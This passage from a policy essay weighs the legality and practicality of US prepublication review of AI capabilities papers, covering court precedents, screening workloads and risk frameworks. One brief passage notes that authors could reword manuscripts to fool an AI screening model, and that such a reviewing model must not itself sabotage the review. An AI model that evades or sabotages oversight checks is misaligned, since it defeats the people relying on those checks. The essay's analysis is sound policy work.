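In September another Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter that described the bomb's design. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on the injunction or on whether the government may treat a private citizen's work as secret from the moment it is created.

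The ban lasted about six months. The lawsuit probably shortened it, because it showed everyone that Morland had got something right. A court fight over an AI paper would have the same effect, and far more people would have the means to look for the missing method.

### When code counts as speech

AI researchers usually publish code with their papers, and courts have treated code differently from prose. The leading cases arose from export controls on encryption.

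Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code, the version programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. After he sued, officials said the paper had never needed a licence.

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and the majority had "no doubt" that a licence for publishing equations would face scrutiny as a prior restraint. The majority found three faults in the export rules. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered hardly a limit.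 The 90-day deadline stopped applying once officials referred a case to the president. An author who was refused a licence could not go to court.

The government had argued that it cared only about what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority replied that if having any function removed constitutional protection, the government could one day restrict ordinary speech because computers respond to spoken commands. The dissenting judge thought most people want encryption code in order to encrypt things, and would have treated exporting it as conduct.

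The ruling is no longer law. The Ninth Circuit's two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion on 30 September and granted a rehearing before a larger panel. By then the government was relaxing its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein had also won in the trial court in August 1997, but the judge suspended her own injunction two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. So more than four years after he sued, he still had no order in force protecting him, and an AI paper held up that long would have lost its value.

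The second case was also a smaller victory than people often remember. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the newly relaxed rules first. A third encryption case, *Karn v. US Department of State*, also went back to a lower court, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

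The Junger judges indicated that the government would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a restriction must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way".

In the third leading case, Universal City Studios v. Corley, the government's side won. The hacker magazine 2600 had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans such tools. The Second Circuit (2001) accepted that programs are speech when they convey information to a reader, but it upheld a ban on posting DeCSS because the ban was aimed only at what the program made a computer do. The judges reasoned that anyone can run a program with a click, whereas a blueprint or a recipe does nothing until a person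 understands and acts on it.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit went further in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. It held that purely functional code gets no First Amendment protection, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. It dismissed the claim of Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the files, because the company had not explained how its files did so. The opinion is attached to the company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court. The company has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. If the Court takes it, the decision could settle much of the law on AI code as well.

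### A paper, its code and the model

Suppose the university group wants to release the paper on its new training method, the code that runs the method, and the weights of a model it trained.

Papers have the strongest protection. A paper's only function is to inform its readers, so the reasoning used to uphold the DeCSS ban doesn't apply. An agency would withhold a paper because of what readers might learn from it, which makes the restriction content-based. The restriction must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. It also faces the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Even while discussing software, the Ninth Circuit panel remarked that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". The panel also rejected the idea that cutting an author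 off from foreign readers is a lesser restriction, which is a problem for review meant to keep papers from rivals.

The training code is a closer case. If it is readable and other researchers study it to understand the method, the group could probably meet even the Third Circuit's test. The government would then argue that it was regulating only what the code does, and ask for intermediate scrutiny. This argument worked in the DeCSS case partly because the program did its harm as soon as someone ran it. Training code produces nothing dangerous until someone adds data, many chips and weeks of computation. The government would also have to show that holding the code back makes a material difference, which would be hard because, on the earlier base-case assumptions, a review delays the average advance by only about two weeks.

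Mark and Scher think that weights are probably unprotected, because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. They compare weights to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs directly, and report that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it. The panel actually expressed "no opinion" on object code, since Bernstein's case didn't involve any, and the Second Circuit noted that experienced programmers can read it. Mark and Scher's conclusion is still plausible for a frontier model, which people download to use. It's less convincing for a small model that interpretability researchers publish so that colleagues can check a claim about its internal workings, because those researchers could argue that the weights are part of their scientific communication.

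Prepublication review mainly concerns research papers, but officials have a weaker legal case for restricting papers than for restricting code or model weights. If they restricted only the code or weights, the paper would still make the method public.

### Consent and licensing

Courts have upheld some forms of prepublication review for decades. The best known applies to people who agreed to it in exchange for access to secrets. Frank Snepp signed such an agreement when he joined the CIA. In 1977, after leaving the agency, he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in Snepp v. United States (1980) the Supreme Court upheld the agreement and let the government take his earnings from the book.

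The government could use similar agreements for AI researchers who work in its laboratories, hold security clearances or receive withheld papers from the agency. But the university group invented its method without access to secrets and never signed such an agreement.

The government may not be able to require prepublication review in exchange for a research grant. In Stanford University v. Sullivan (1991), a federal trial court held that a contract for artificial heart research violated the First Amendment by requiring Stanford's scientists to get official approval before publishing preliminary results, even though the government was paying for the work. This is only one trial court's decision, but it makes a grant condition a riskier way to impose review than it first appears. A condition that only required authors to send the agency a copy and wait a few days would be easier to defend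 than one that let officials block publication.

The other form that has survived is licensing with strict procedures. In 1965 the Supreme Court heard the case of Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The justices ruled for him in Freedman v. Maryland, but they did not forbid film licensing altogether. They required a state that wanted to keep it to provide certain safeguards:

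- the censor must decide within a short, fixed time
- if the censor wants to ban the film, the censor must go to court and prove that the ban is justified
- the court must decide promptly

Judges disagree about whether the government must always start the lawsuit. In a later case about licences for adult businesses, three justices thought it need not, because a business that wants to open will probably sue anyway. A graduate student with a preprint has less money and less reason to sue. The exceptions also tend to cover schemes in which officials don't judge content, such as permits for events in a park, whereas reviewing AI research would consist almost entirely of judging content.

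These safeguards control how officials decide without expanding what they may ban. Maryland's censors were looking for obscene films, which the Constitution doesn't protect, while a paper on training methods is protected speech. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still lose in court because it had no valid reason to hold the paper.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. They regard research classification as a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban that the government can defend only if it prevents direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They regard licensing of AI models as an "administrative" one, which courts can uphold if its procedures are good. Mandatory prepublication review of papers would be both. Courts would judge the duty to submit papers as a licensing scheme, as the Ninth Circuit panel did in Bernstein's case, and would then judge each refusal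 as an outright ban.

### Whether a few months of acceleration are enough

Mark and Scher conclude that a restraint on AI research would need hard evidence of harm. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power as nuclear weapons had, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones".

The university group's method cuts the computation needed for training by a third. A developer whose computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent trend for notable models, gets an equivalent gain from new chips in about four months:

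$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 3.3} \times 12 \approx 4.1$$

So publishing the paper would bring other developers forward by about four months, and only until they would have found the method themselves.

Supporters of review can point out that Warren accepted this kind of harm. He found that the article would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up other countries' hydrogen bomb programmes, even though those countries would still have needed factories, scientists and probably years of work. Supporters can argue that if a faster route to a dangerous technology was enough to block an article in 1979, it should be enough to block a paper that brings superintelligence closer. Warren's comparison of the two mistakes also applies, since an agency can release a withheld paper later but can't recall a published one.

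His ruling is hard to rely on. It is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it. Some of his findings are also weaker than his conclusion. He found that the article "could" help a medium-sized country move faster and "could" materially reduce the time it needed, then concluded that publication "will" cause immediate damage. Stewart's test requires that the damage "surely" follow, and an appeals court might well have noticed that "could" falls short of that.

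The bigger difference is that nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb does, since the United States had first exploded one 26 years earlier. To stop the group's paper, the government would have to prove that AI arriving a few months early would cause a catastrophe, and that this particular paper would cause the speedup. The government's evidence of danger is better than it was when Mark and Scher wrote, because officials now worry about what specific models can do, such as the hacking ability that led to the June 2026 controls on Anthropic. But that evidence concerns finished systems. Before the group's paper could lead to harm, someone would have to adopt the method, train a much larger model, and misuse it or lose control of it.

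Comparing the two mistakes can also justify too much restriction. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any loss of free speech, and the exception for troop ships could grow to cover most of science. Warren admitted that only time could tell whether the choice was as stark as he feared.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, bases a more practical argument on how officials use such power. In 2026 it objected to the controls on Anthropic's models because other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. It also accused the Pentagon of punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a court has temporarily blocked those sanctions. EFF considers export controls especially suspect when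 the government imposes them alone, "without clear and fair standards". An agency that can hold a lab's papers without explanation could punish a critic in the same way, and the secrecy of the review would make this hard to prove.

EFF's argument concerns models rather than papers. EFF accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations" if they are rational and even-handed. Its objection would be stronger against a review of papers, which are closer to ordinary speech, but a narrow rule with published criteria would address part of it.

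The government would almost certainly fail Stewart's test if it tried to block a paper on general training efficiency, or most of the other papers that a capabilities review is meant to catch, including the one on the transformer. It would have a better chance with the few capabilities papers where little would stand between publication and misuse. An example would be a tested recipe for turning a model people already have on their computers into one that gives working instructions for a pathogen.

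### The design most likely to survive

A cautious Congress would start by requiring review only for people who agree to it in return for access to secrets, and let everyone else ask for advice. This would be fairly safe in court, but it would not cover most capabilities papers.

If Congress also wanted a compulsory review, the statute should define its scope as a short list of methods with a measurable test, and explain why each method is dangerous. Warren thought it mattered greatly that Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear data, because the government had no such law in the Pentagon Papers case. But a statute can't lower the constitutional standard, and neither can a treaty, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that international agreements can't override constitutional rights.

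The agency might have 14 days to clear a paper. If it missed the deadline, the authors could publish. If it objected, it would have to go to court, present its evidence and ask for a ruling within 30 days. It could ask to remove only the details that readers need to reproduce the method. The authors could still announce that they had a result, say that the government was trying to suppress part of it, and criticize the decision, so they would not be in Knoll's position. Any ban would expire after a few months unless the agency proved its case again, and would end at once if the method appeared elsewhere.

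Papers, code and weights should have separate rules. In Bernstein's case, the government asked the Ninth Circuit to strike down only the part of the regulations that covered source code. The judges found the provisions too entangled to separate and refused to edit them line by line. With separate rules, those on code and weights might survive if a court struck down the one on papers.

Congress could avoid the presumption against prior restraint by punishing publication afterwards instead of reviewing papers first. Justice White suggested in the Pentagon Papers case that the government might be able to prosecute newspapers it couldn't stop from publishing. A criminal law on AI papers would still have to pass strict scrutiny, and it could only deter publication, since the paper would already be public by the time of a trial.

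All these safeguards reduce what the review can achieve. If the courts rejected every request for a ban, no paper would wait longer than the 44 days. With a mean rediscovery time of six months, a held paper would then reach outsiders about 1.3 months later than it otherwise would. Under the other base-case assumptions, the average delay across all advances would be about four days.

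## Collecting and screening papers and code

An agency with 14 days to clear a paper must first obtain it, then quickly decide whether a specialist should review it. Both steps are difficult because AI researchers publish in several places at once, usually in a hurry.

### How results reach the public

Researchers time most papers to the deadlines of three yearly conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They tend to run experiments until the deadline, submit, and post the same manuscript on arXiv within weeks. The transformer paper appeared there 24 days after the 2017 NeurIPS deadline, and FlashAttention 8 days after the 2022 one. arXiv usually publishes a submission within a few days.

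The conferences are much slower. NeurIPS required papers by 6 May 2026 and gave authors its decisions 141 days later, on 24 September. By then, a preprint could have been public for four months.

Authors usually put their code on GitHub and any model weights on Hugging Face, the main public hosting sites for each. Some important methods spread this way without a paper. Keller Jordan introduced the optimiser Muon in late 2024 through a public code repository, posts on X and a blog article. By July 2025 the Chinese lab Moonshot had used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. A mandate that covered only manuscripts would not have applied to Muon until other people wrote papers about it.

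The volume of papers is large and growing fast. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions across all subjects in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Computer scientists contributed 136,823 papers in 2025, according to *Article statistics for 2025*. The machine learning section alone had 3,460 entries in *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) and 3,743 in *Authors and titles for February 2026* (2026). Some of these entries may belong mainly to another section.

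Conference numbers are similar. NeurIPS handled about 21,600 submissions in 2025 with some 20,500 reviewers, according to IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025 a guide to key papers trends stats*. ICML received about 12,100 that year, and ICLR about 19,500 for its 2026 meeting. Adding these up would count many papers twice, because authors often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference.

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). AI-written papers account for some of the growth. Submissions to the AI section grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi 2026). Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, but October's total was still 4% higher than September's.

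The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council says that good papers can be delayed "days or weeks" because moderators are busy with bad ones (Gault, 2026). The moderators are volunteers who check only that a paper is a genuine contribution to its field, which is much easier to judge than whether it will speed up AI.

Most AI-assisted papers still have human authors who did real research. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined the ICLR 2026 submissions and judged about 1% of the manuscripts to be fully AI-generated. It judged 21% of the peer reviews to be fully AI-generated, which suggests that overworked reviewers hand their work to AI more readily than authors do. NeurIPS (2026) required the papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written, but a government agency could hardly refuse to read AI-written papers, because they can still contain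 better training methods.

### Who has to hand the paper in

The law could put the duty to submit on the author, the author's institution, or whoever hosts the work.

Authors know best what their paper contains, and a duty on them to submit work for review covers blog posts and code as easily as manuscripts. But the agency learns about a missing submission only when the paper appears, which is too late. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that arXiv's new cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors take turns. Authors could divide up posting in the same way under a review law, so the law would have to bind every author who knew that a paper lacked clearance.

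Universities and companies are easier to supervise than individual researchers because there are fewer of them and they have more to lose. The life-sciences policy already works through institutions. The agency could also compare each institution's clearances with the number of papers its researchers post, which arXiv ranks in *Submissions by Institution*. A university with 900 postings and 12 clearances would attract attention. But the system would miss researchers without an employer in the field, and projects done in people's spare time. Cautious university lawyers would probably submit far too much, because the university would be penalized for a missed paper while the author would bear the delay.

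Requiring hosts to check for clearance has the widest reach. If arXiv had to refuse any covered paper without a clearance number, the rule would apply to a professor in Zurich as well as one in Ohio. Conferences could ask for the same number. But the professor in Zurich could use a European server instead, and anyone can put a PDF on a personal website. Screening code on GitHub would be even harder than screening papers on arXiv, because programmers change code continually and no single upload counts as publication.

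A combination would work better than any of these alone. Authors would submit their work, the agency would issue a number, hosts would check it, and institutions would be held responsible for repeated failures. Leading medical journals introduced a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. That rule had force because doctors need journal publications for their careers, but an AI researcher with a useful method can get the attention and job offers they want from a blog post.

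### How many papers reviewers would have to read

Suppose authors submit $N$ papers a year, of which $K$ matter. An initial screen catches a share $s$ of the important papers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. Reviewers then receive

$$sK + f(N-K)$$

papers. With $N = 100{,}000$, $K = 500$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the screen sends them $450 + 4{,}975 = 5{,}425$ papers, of which 8% matter. It misses 50 important ones. At ten hours a paper and 1,800 working hours a year, the agency needs about 30 full-time reviewers.

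| What changes from the base case | Papers sent to reviewers | Share that matter | Important papers missed | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,425 | 8% | 50 | 30 |
| All computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 (136,823) | 7,266 | 6% | 50 | 40 |
| Machine learning section only, at January 2026's rate (41,520 a year) | 2,501 | 18% | 50, plus any in other sections | 14 |
| Volume doubles but the number of important papers doesn't | 10,425 | 4% | 50 | 58 |
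| Only 36 papers matter | 5,031 | 0.6% | 4 | 28 |
| Screen wrongly flags 1% | 1,445 | 31% | 50 | 8 |
| Screen wrongly flags 20% | 20,350 | 2% | 50 | 113 |

The figure of 500 important papers is the least certain input. Barnett found only 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two leading models, and they appeared over many years. Even if all 36 had come out in one year, fewer than one in 150 of the papers reviewed would have contained one. Reviewers who see so few important papers will probably either start approving everything or hold anything that looks unusual.

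Thirty reviewers, or even 113, is a small staff for a government agency. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because the people who can recognise an important training method are the ones frontier labs most want to hire.

The screen sends reviewers 90% of important papers, but the agency catches only those that the reviewers recognise. To catch 70% of important papers overall, as assumed in the model of delay, reviewers would have to recognise 78% of the important papers they receive ($0.9 \times 0.78 \approx 0.70$). That seems optimistic for papers whose benefit shows only in large models.

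The number of submissions also varies by month. In 2025, monthly computer science submissions to arXiv ranged from 8,432 in January to 13,732 in October. Suppose the agency had enough staff for an average month, about 11,400 papers, and flagged the same share throughout the year. Its spare time in January wouldn't have helped in autumn. It would have been about 13 days behind by the end of October and still 12 days behind at the end of the year. Under a 14-day limit, waiting in the queue would have used up nearly all the time allowed for review.

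### Whether software can do the sorting

The automated classifiers that Scher suggests could easily sort papers by subject. They could also find the saving a paper claims and check whether its baseline is fair. Predicting which new method other people will adopt is much harder, and humans are not good at it either.

NeurIPS tested its reviewers in 2021 by sending 882 submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up the accepted papers from a similar experiment in 2014 and found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations. Reviewers for ICLR 2013 rejected the first paper on word2vec, which soon became a standard way to represent words as lists of numbers.

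An agency deciding whether to allow publication cannot use software that relies on how the network of citations around a paper develops after publication. *Learning on Knowledge Graph Dynamics Provides an Early Warning of Impactful Research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) describes one such system, which picked out 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies in a retrospective test.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something closer to what an agency needs by giving models two competing research ideas and asking which would score better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that they trained for the task and connected to a paper search was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64%, against 49% for human experts. It was also right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas. Frontier models that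 had not been trained for the task did no better than chance.

How good would the screen in the base case have to be? Suppose it gives each paper a score, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that important papers score $d$ standard deviations higher on average. The chance that a random important paper outscores a random unimportant one is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Catching 90% of important papers while flagging only 5% of the rest requires $d \approx 2.93$, so the screen has to rank such a pair correctly 98% of the time. At 77%, catching 90% would mean flagging about 59% of everything else, and the agency would need some 330 reviewers.

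This comparison slightly understates how well the software would do. Wen and colleagues compared ideas that addressed the same problem, whereas most of the papers an agency screened would be about things like traffic accidents or heart monitors, which are easy to dismiss. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025. But the software would probably still miss the papers that matter most, like the one on the transformer.

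The agency would learn more from running a paper's code than from reading the paper. About half of Barnett's innovations took no more than $10^{21}$ operations to develop. One H100 running at a realistic $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need 29 days for an experiment that size, so about 430 of them could run one for each of the 5,425 flagged papers in a year. A government could easily afford that. The tests would expose false claims and detect savings that appear at small scale, but they would miss methods whose advantage appears only in large models.

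Authors who want quick clearance could also evade the screen by running their manuscripts through a similar model and rewording them until the score falls. Scher says that an AI model reviewing a lab's code must likewise resist manipulation by the people it checks, and must not itself try to sabotage the review.

### What conference ethics reviews catch

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible benefits and harms. It also let technical reviewers refer papers to ethics specialists. In 2021 reviewers referred 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%, which is close to the workload assumed in the screening calculations.

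The specialists looked for problems such as privacy violations, biased data and missing consent from the people studied. They had no instruction to check whether a paper would speed up AI progress, and the conference gave awards to papers that did. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which showed how much language models gain from size and also discussed misuse, bias and energy consumption, won a best paper award in 2020. The Chinchilla paper won an award in 2022. Both had been on arXiv for months before the conference accepted them.

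So ethics review is decent evidence that busy reviewers will flag a manageable number of papers when given categories to look for. But nobody asked them to look for dangerous capabilities research, so we learn little about whether they could recognise it.

### Delays at the intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies have an easier task when they review former employees' writings, because they look for facts the government has already classified. The federal appeals court that upheld the CIA's review system in 1972 thought a review should take no more than 30 days.

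Some authors have waited far longer. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited 11 months for the agency to clear a book. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator who wrote about the torture of prisoners, waited 233 days for the Defense Department, which then demanded 113 cuts. Both joined a lawsuit against the review system in 2019 and lost on appeal in 2021.

These are among the worst cases, since people whose reviews are quick don't sue, but they show what can happen without a binding deadline. Several offices may each want to see a manuscript, and an official who clears a secret by mistake risks more than one who delays a harmless book. If an AI agency took 233 days to review each flagged paper, about 3,200 harmless papers would be waiting at any time in the base case.

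A finished review doesn't always end the wait. John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted his memoir on 30 December 2019. The official in charge of the review concluded in late April 2020 that the book no longer contained classified information, but the White House started a second review and Bolton never got his clearance letter. An AI lab that had annoyed an administration might be held up in the same way.

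### Keeping the submissions secret

Review could make unpublished AI methods easier to steal, because the agency would store papers in one place while officials decide on them, and would mark the most important ones. Without review, a spy would have to break into many labs and work out which files mattered.

Government and academic systems have both failed to protect confidential data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people, mostly from background checks for security clearances. In November 2025 a flaw in OpenReview, which handles submissions for ICLR and other conferences, exposed the identities of anonymous reviewers.

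The agency could reduce the risk by deleting cleared papers and keeping held ones on computers with no internet connection. It could also avoid collecting most papers. Scher describes software that would read code, experiment logs and documents inside a lab and report only possible violations, without showing inspectors the proprietary details. The same kind of software could screen manuscripts at a university and send the agency only those it flagged. But a spy would want the flagged papers most, and reviewers outside the agency might need to see them.

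### Removing a paper and publishing abroad

If someone posts a paper without clearance, the agency can order the host to remove it. arXiv rarely removes anything completely. By 12 March 2026 it had received 2,980,812 submissions and deleted 156 articles, according to *Monthly Submissions* (2026). When authors withdraw a paper, earlier versions normally stay available. A court order could change that policy, but it would not remove the copies on readers' computers or in the datasets that companies download in bulk.

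Bolton's publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies when the government asked a court to stop his book in June 2020. The judge thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement but refused to block publication because "the damage is done". It might take only an hour for a popular preprint to spread too widely to block.

Copies of a file can survive even when its host agrees to delete it. In June 2020 the US National Institutes of Health removed some early coronavirus sequences from a public archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. A year later Jesse Bloom, a virologist, found the deleted files on Google's cloud storage and reconstructed 13 partial sequences.

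A foreign co-author also makes it harder to prevent publication. On 3 January 2020, Chinese health authorities told laboratories not to publish information about the new virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced its genome by 5 January. On 11 January, Zhang agreed by phone that Edward Holmes, a collaborator in Sydney, could release it, and Holmes posted it on a website run from Edinburgh within about an hour. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day, but the genome was already public.

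An American law would face the same difficulty. It could forbid the university group from sending its method to a co-author in Toronto, but many groups work across borders from the start, and a court would have trouble determining who contributed which idea. A Canadian who developed half of the method could legally post that half. The United States could ask Canada to enforce the hold, but this would probably require a treaty or a similar Canadian law.

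### China's review of COVID-19 papers

China later set up a formal review of research on the virus's origins. Gan, Hu and Watson reported for CNN in April 2020 that two Chinese universities had posted notices of the new rules and then deleted them. A university's academic committee had to check each paper on the origins. The paper then went to the education ministry's science and technology department, which passed it to a task force under the State Council, China's cabinet. The university could submit the paper to a journal only after the task force replied. Other COVID-19 papers needed only the university's approval.

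That December, Kang, Cheng and McNeil reported for the Associated Press that internal documents showed wider control. Officials had ordered researchers to coordinate publication under central direction, and had threatened to hold accountable anyone who published without permission and caused serious harm to society.

The review had several features that an AI agency would want: a narrow subject, institutions to collect the papers, and a government able to punish almost everyone involved. It may well have delayed important evidence. Chinese scientists began taking samples at the Huanan market in Wuhan in January 2020 but didn't post their main analysis until February 2022. Outsiders can't tell how much of that delay came from the review rather than ordinary scientific work.

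But the Chinese government also controlled the evidence. Researchers elsewhere couldn't go to Wuhan and collect the market samples again, so they had practically no way to rediscover some of the findings. A group with a few chips, by contrast, can often rediscover a training method. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a determined state can hold back its own scientists' papers than that holding them back would keep an AI method from others. It also shows how easily a review can protect the government from embarrassment when officials publish neither their criteria nor their decisions.

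### Results that labs never submit

Even if every lab complies, the agency sees only the work that researchers want to publish. Suppose a frontier lab discovers ten training methods, keeps the best seven secret and submits the other three. It has obeyed the law, and the agency has no way to know that the seven exist. If the lab submits nothing the following year, it may have found nothing, or it may have decided that review was too much trouble. Slow reviews would encourage labs to withhold more, and much of their best work probably stays unpublished already.

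Someone has to look inside the lab to learn about the other seven methods. Scher suggests full-time auditors, modelled on the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. Employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no banned research was taking place. These statements would be cheap but would do little against a capable lab determined to cheat.

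Scher's most useful suggestion is to check the code used in large training runs for methods the authorities haven't seen. A lab can hide a small experiment, but to use the method in a frontier model, it eventually has to run it on thousands of chips. The check only works on chips that the authorities monitor. The authorities could also test finished models for unexplained improvements, but researchers can't yet predict well how changes in training affect what a model can do. A lab could attribute a suspiciously good model to better data, and inspectors would have to examine its training records to verify this.

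## Deciding whether a paper may be published

Suppose the screen flags the university group's paper, and a specialist confirms that the new method cuts training computation by a third. The agency still has to decide whether the group may publish, and it can't judge by the size of the improvement alone. Releasing a large improvement can be harmless if rivals already have it, and even a small one can be dangerous if it is the last thing a criminal needs.

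### What a reviewer needs to find out

A sensible first question is what the paper adds to public knowledge. Authors often reply that it adds little because every part of the method is already in print. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that a paper gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which could otherwise take a reader much time and skill. Judge Warren made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb article.

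The reviewer then needs to know who could use the method. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply it but not capable enough to have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Few companies fall in this zone when a method only helps in very large training runs, because most of those with enough chips to use it could probably find it themselves.

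The reviewer therefore next has to estimate the rediscovery time, which nobody can observe in advance. They can count the groups working on the same problem, check how close those groups' latest papers come to the result, and work out how many chips the experiments need.

Withholding a paper can also hinder safety work. University safety researchers could use the group's method to train larger models on the same budget. Officials who set limits on computing power would need to know about the method to adjust those limits. The reviewer needs to weigh these losses before judging whether releasing part of the paper would keep most of the benefit.

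Biologists already have a procedure like this. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that others could misuse. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) includes a flow chart in which the reviewer lists the risks, then asks whether they are so severe that no benefit could outweigh them. They would be if the paper let someone with ordinary skills and materials, and little further information, soon cause severe harm to many people, and no adequate countermeasure existed. Otherwise, the reviewer goes on to consider the benefits.

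The university group's paper doesn't come close to meeting those conditions, and hardly any paper on general training efficiency would. But NSABB also lets a single factor decide a case. If the possible harm is great enough, how near it is and how easy the misuse would be may matter less. A reviewer who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone could use that clause to hold almost any capabilities paper. Unless the agency decides beforehand how much weight to give a severe but remote harm, the outcome will depend on which reviewer gets the paper.

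### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI described the model in a paper but at first withheld the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages until November. OpenAI made these decisions itself, with no public authority involved. It called the approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics also borrowed from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding the weights was futile.

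Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these borrowed norms suit AI. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain a lot if they didn't already know about the danger, if many people will work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

Publishing software flaws usually favours defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates install it on most machines. Hackers also find flaws on their own fairly easily, so keeping them secret offers less protection.

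Many misuses of AI exploit how people behave rather than a mistake in a program. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that when they filtered its articles with its detector, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on them.

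Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". They reason from examples and don't estimate the fraction. Their argument also fits some areas of AI better than others. If a new method makes models better at finding software flaws, for instance, defenders can use it to find and patch them, which is close to the situation in computer security.

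They also reject a popular excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. A government agency, however, can ignore the excuse when the other group is in its own country, because it can hold that group's paper too, but not when the group is in a country it has no power over.

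The framework covers only deliberate misuse, though an appendix suggests extending it to careless users. For a general training method, the "attackers" would then be developers who might build a dangerous system sooner, and the "defenders" would be safety researchers. Supporters of a halt can argue that such a method favours attackers, since it gives developers a more capable model while safety researchers still have no reliable fix to share. Opponents can reply that the developers closest to building such a system are the most likely to have the method already. Which side is right depends on how long the leading labs would take to rediscover the method, which outsiders know least about.

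### Five possible decisions

| Decision | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Others have the method or soon will; misuse would take much more than the paper; defenders need it | An optimiser similar to ones that several groups are already testing |
| Delay | A defence is on its way, and rediscovery will probably take longer than the delay | A way of finding a type of software flaw, until companies have patched it |
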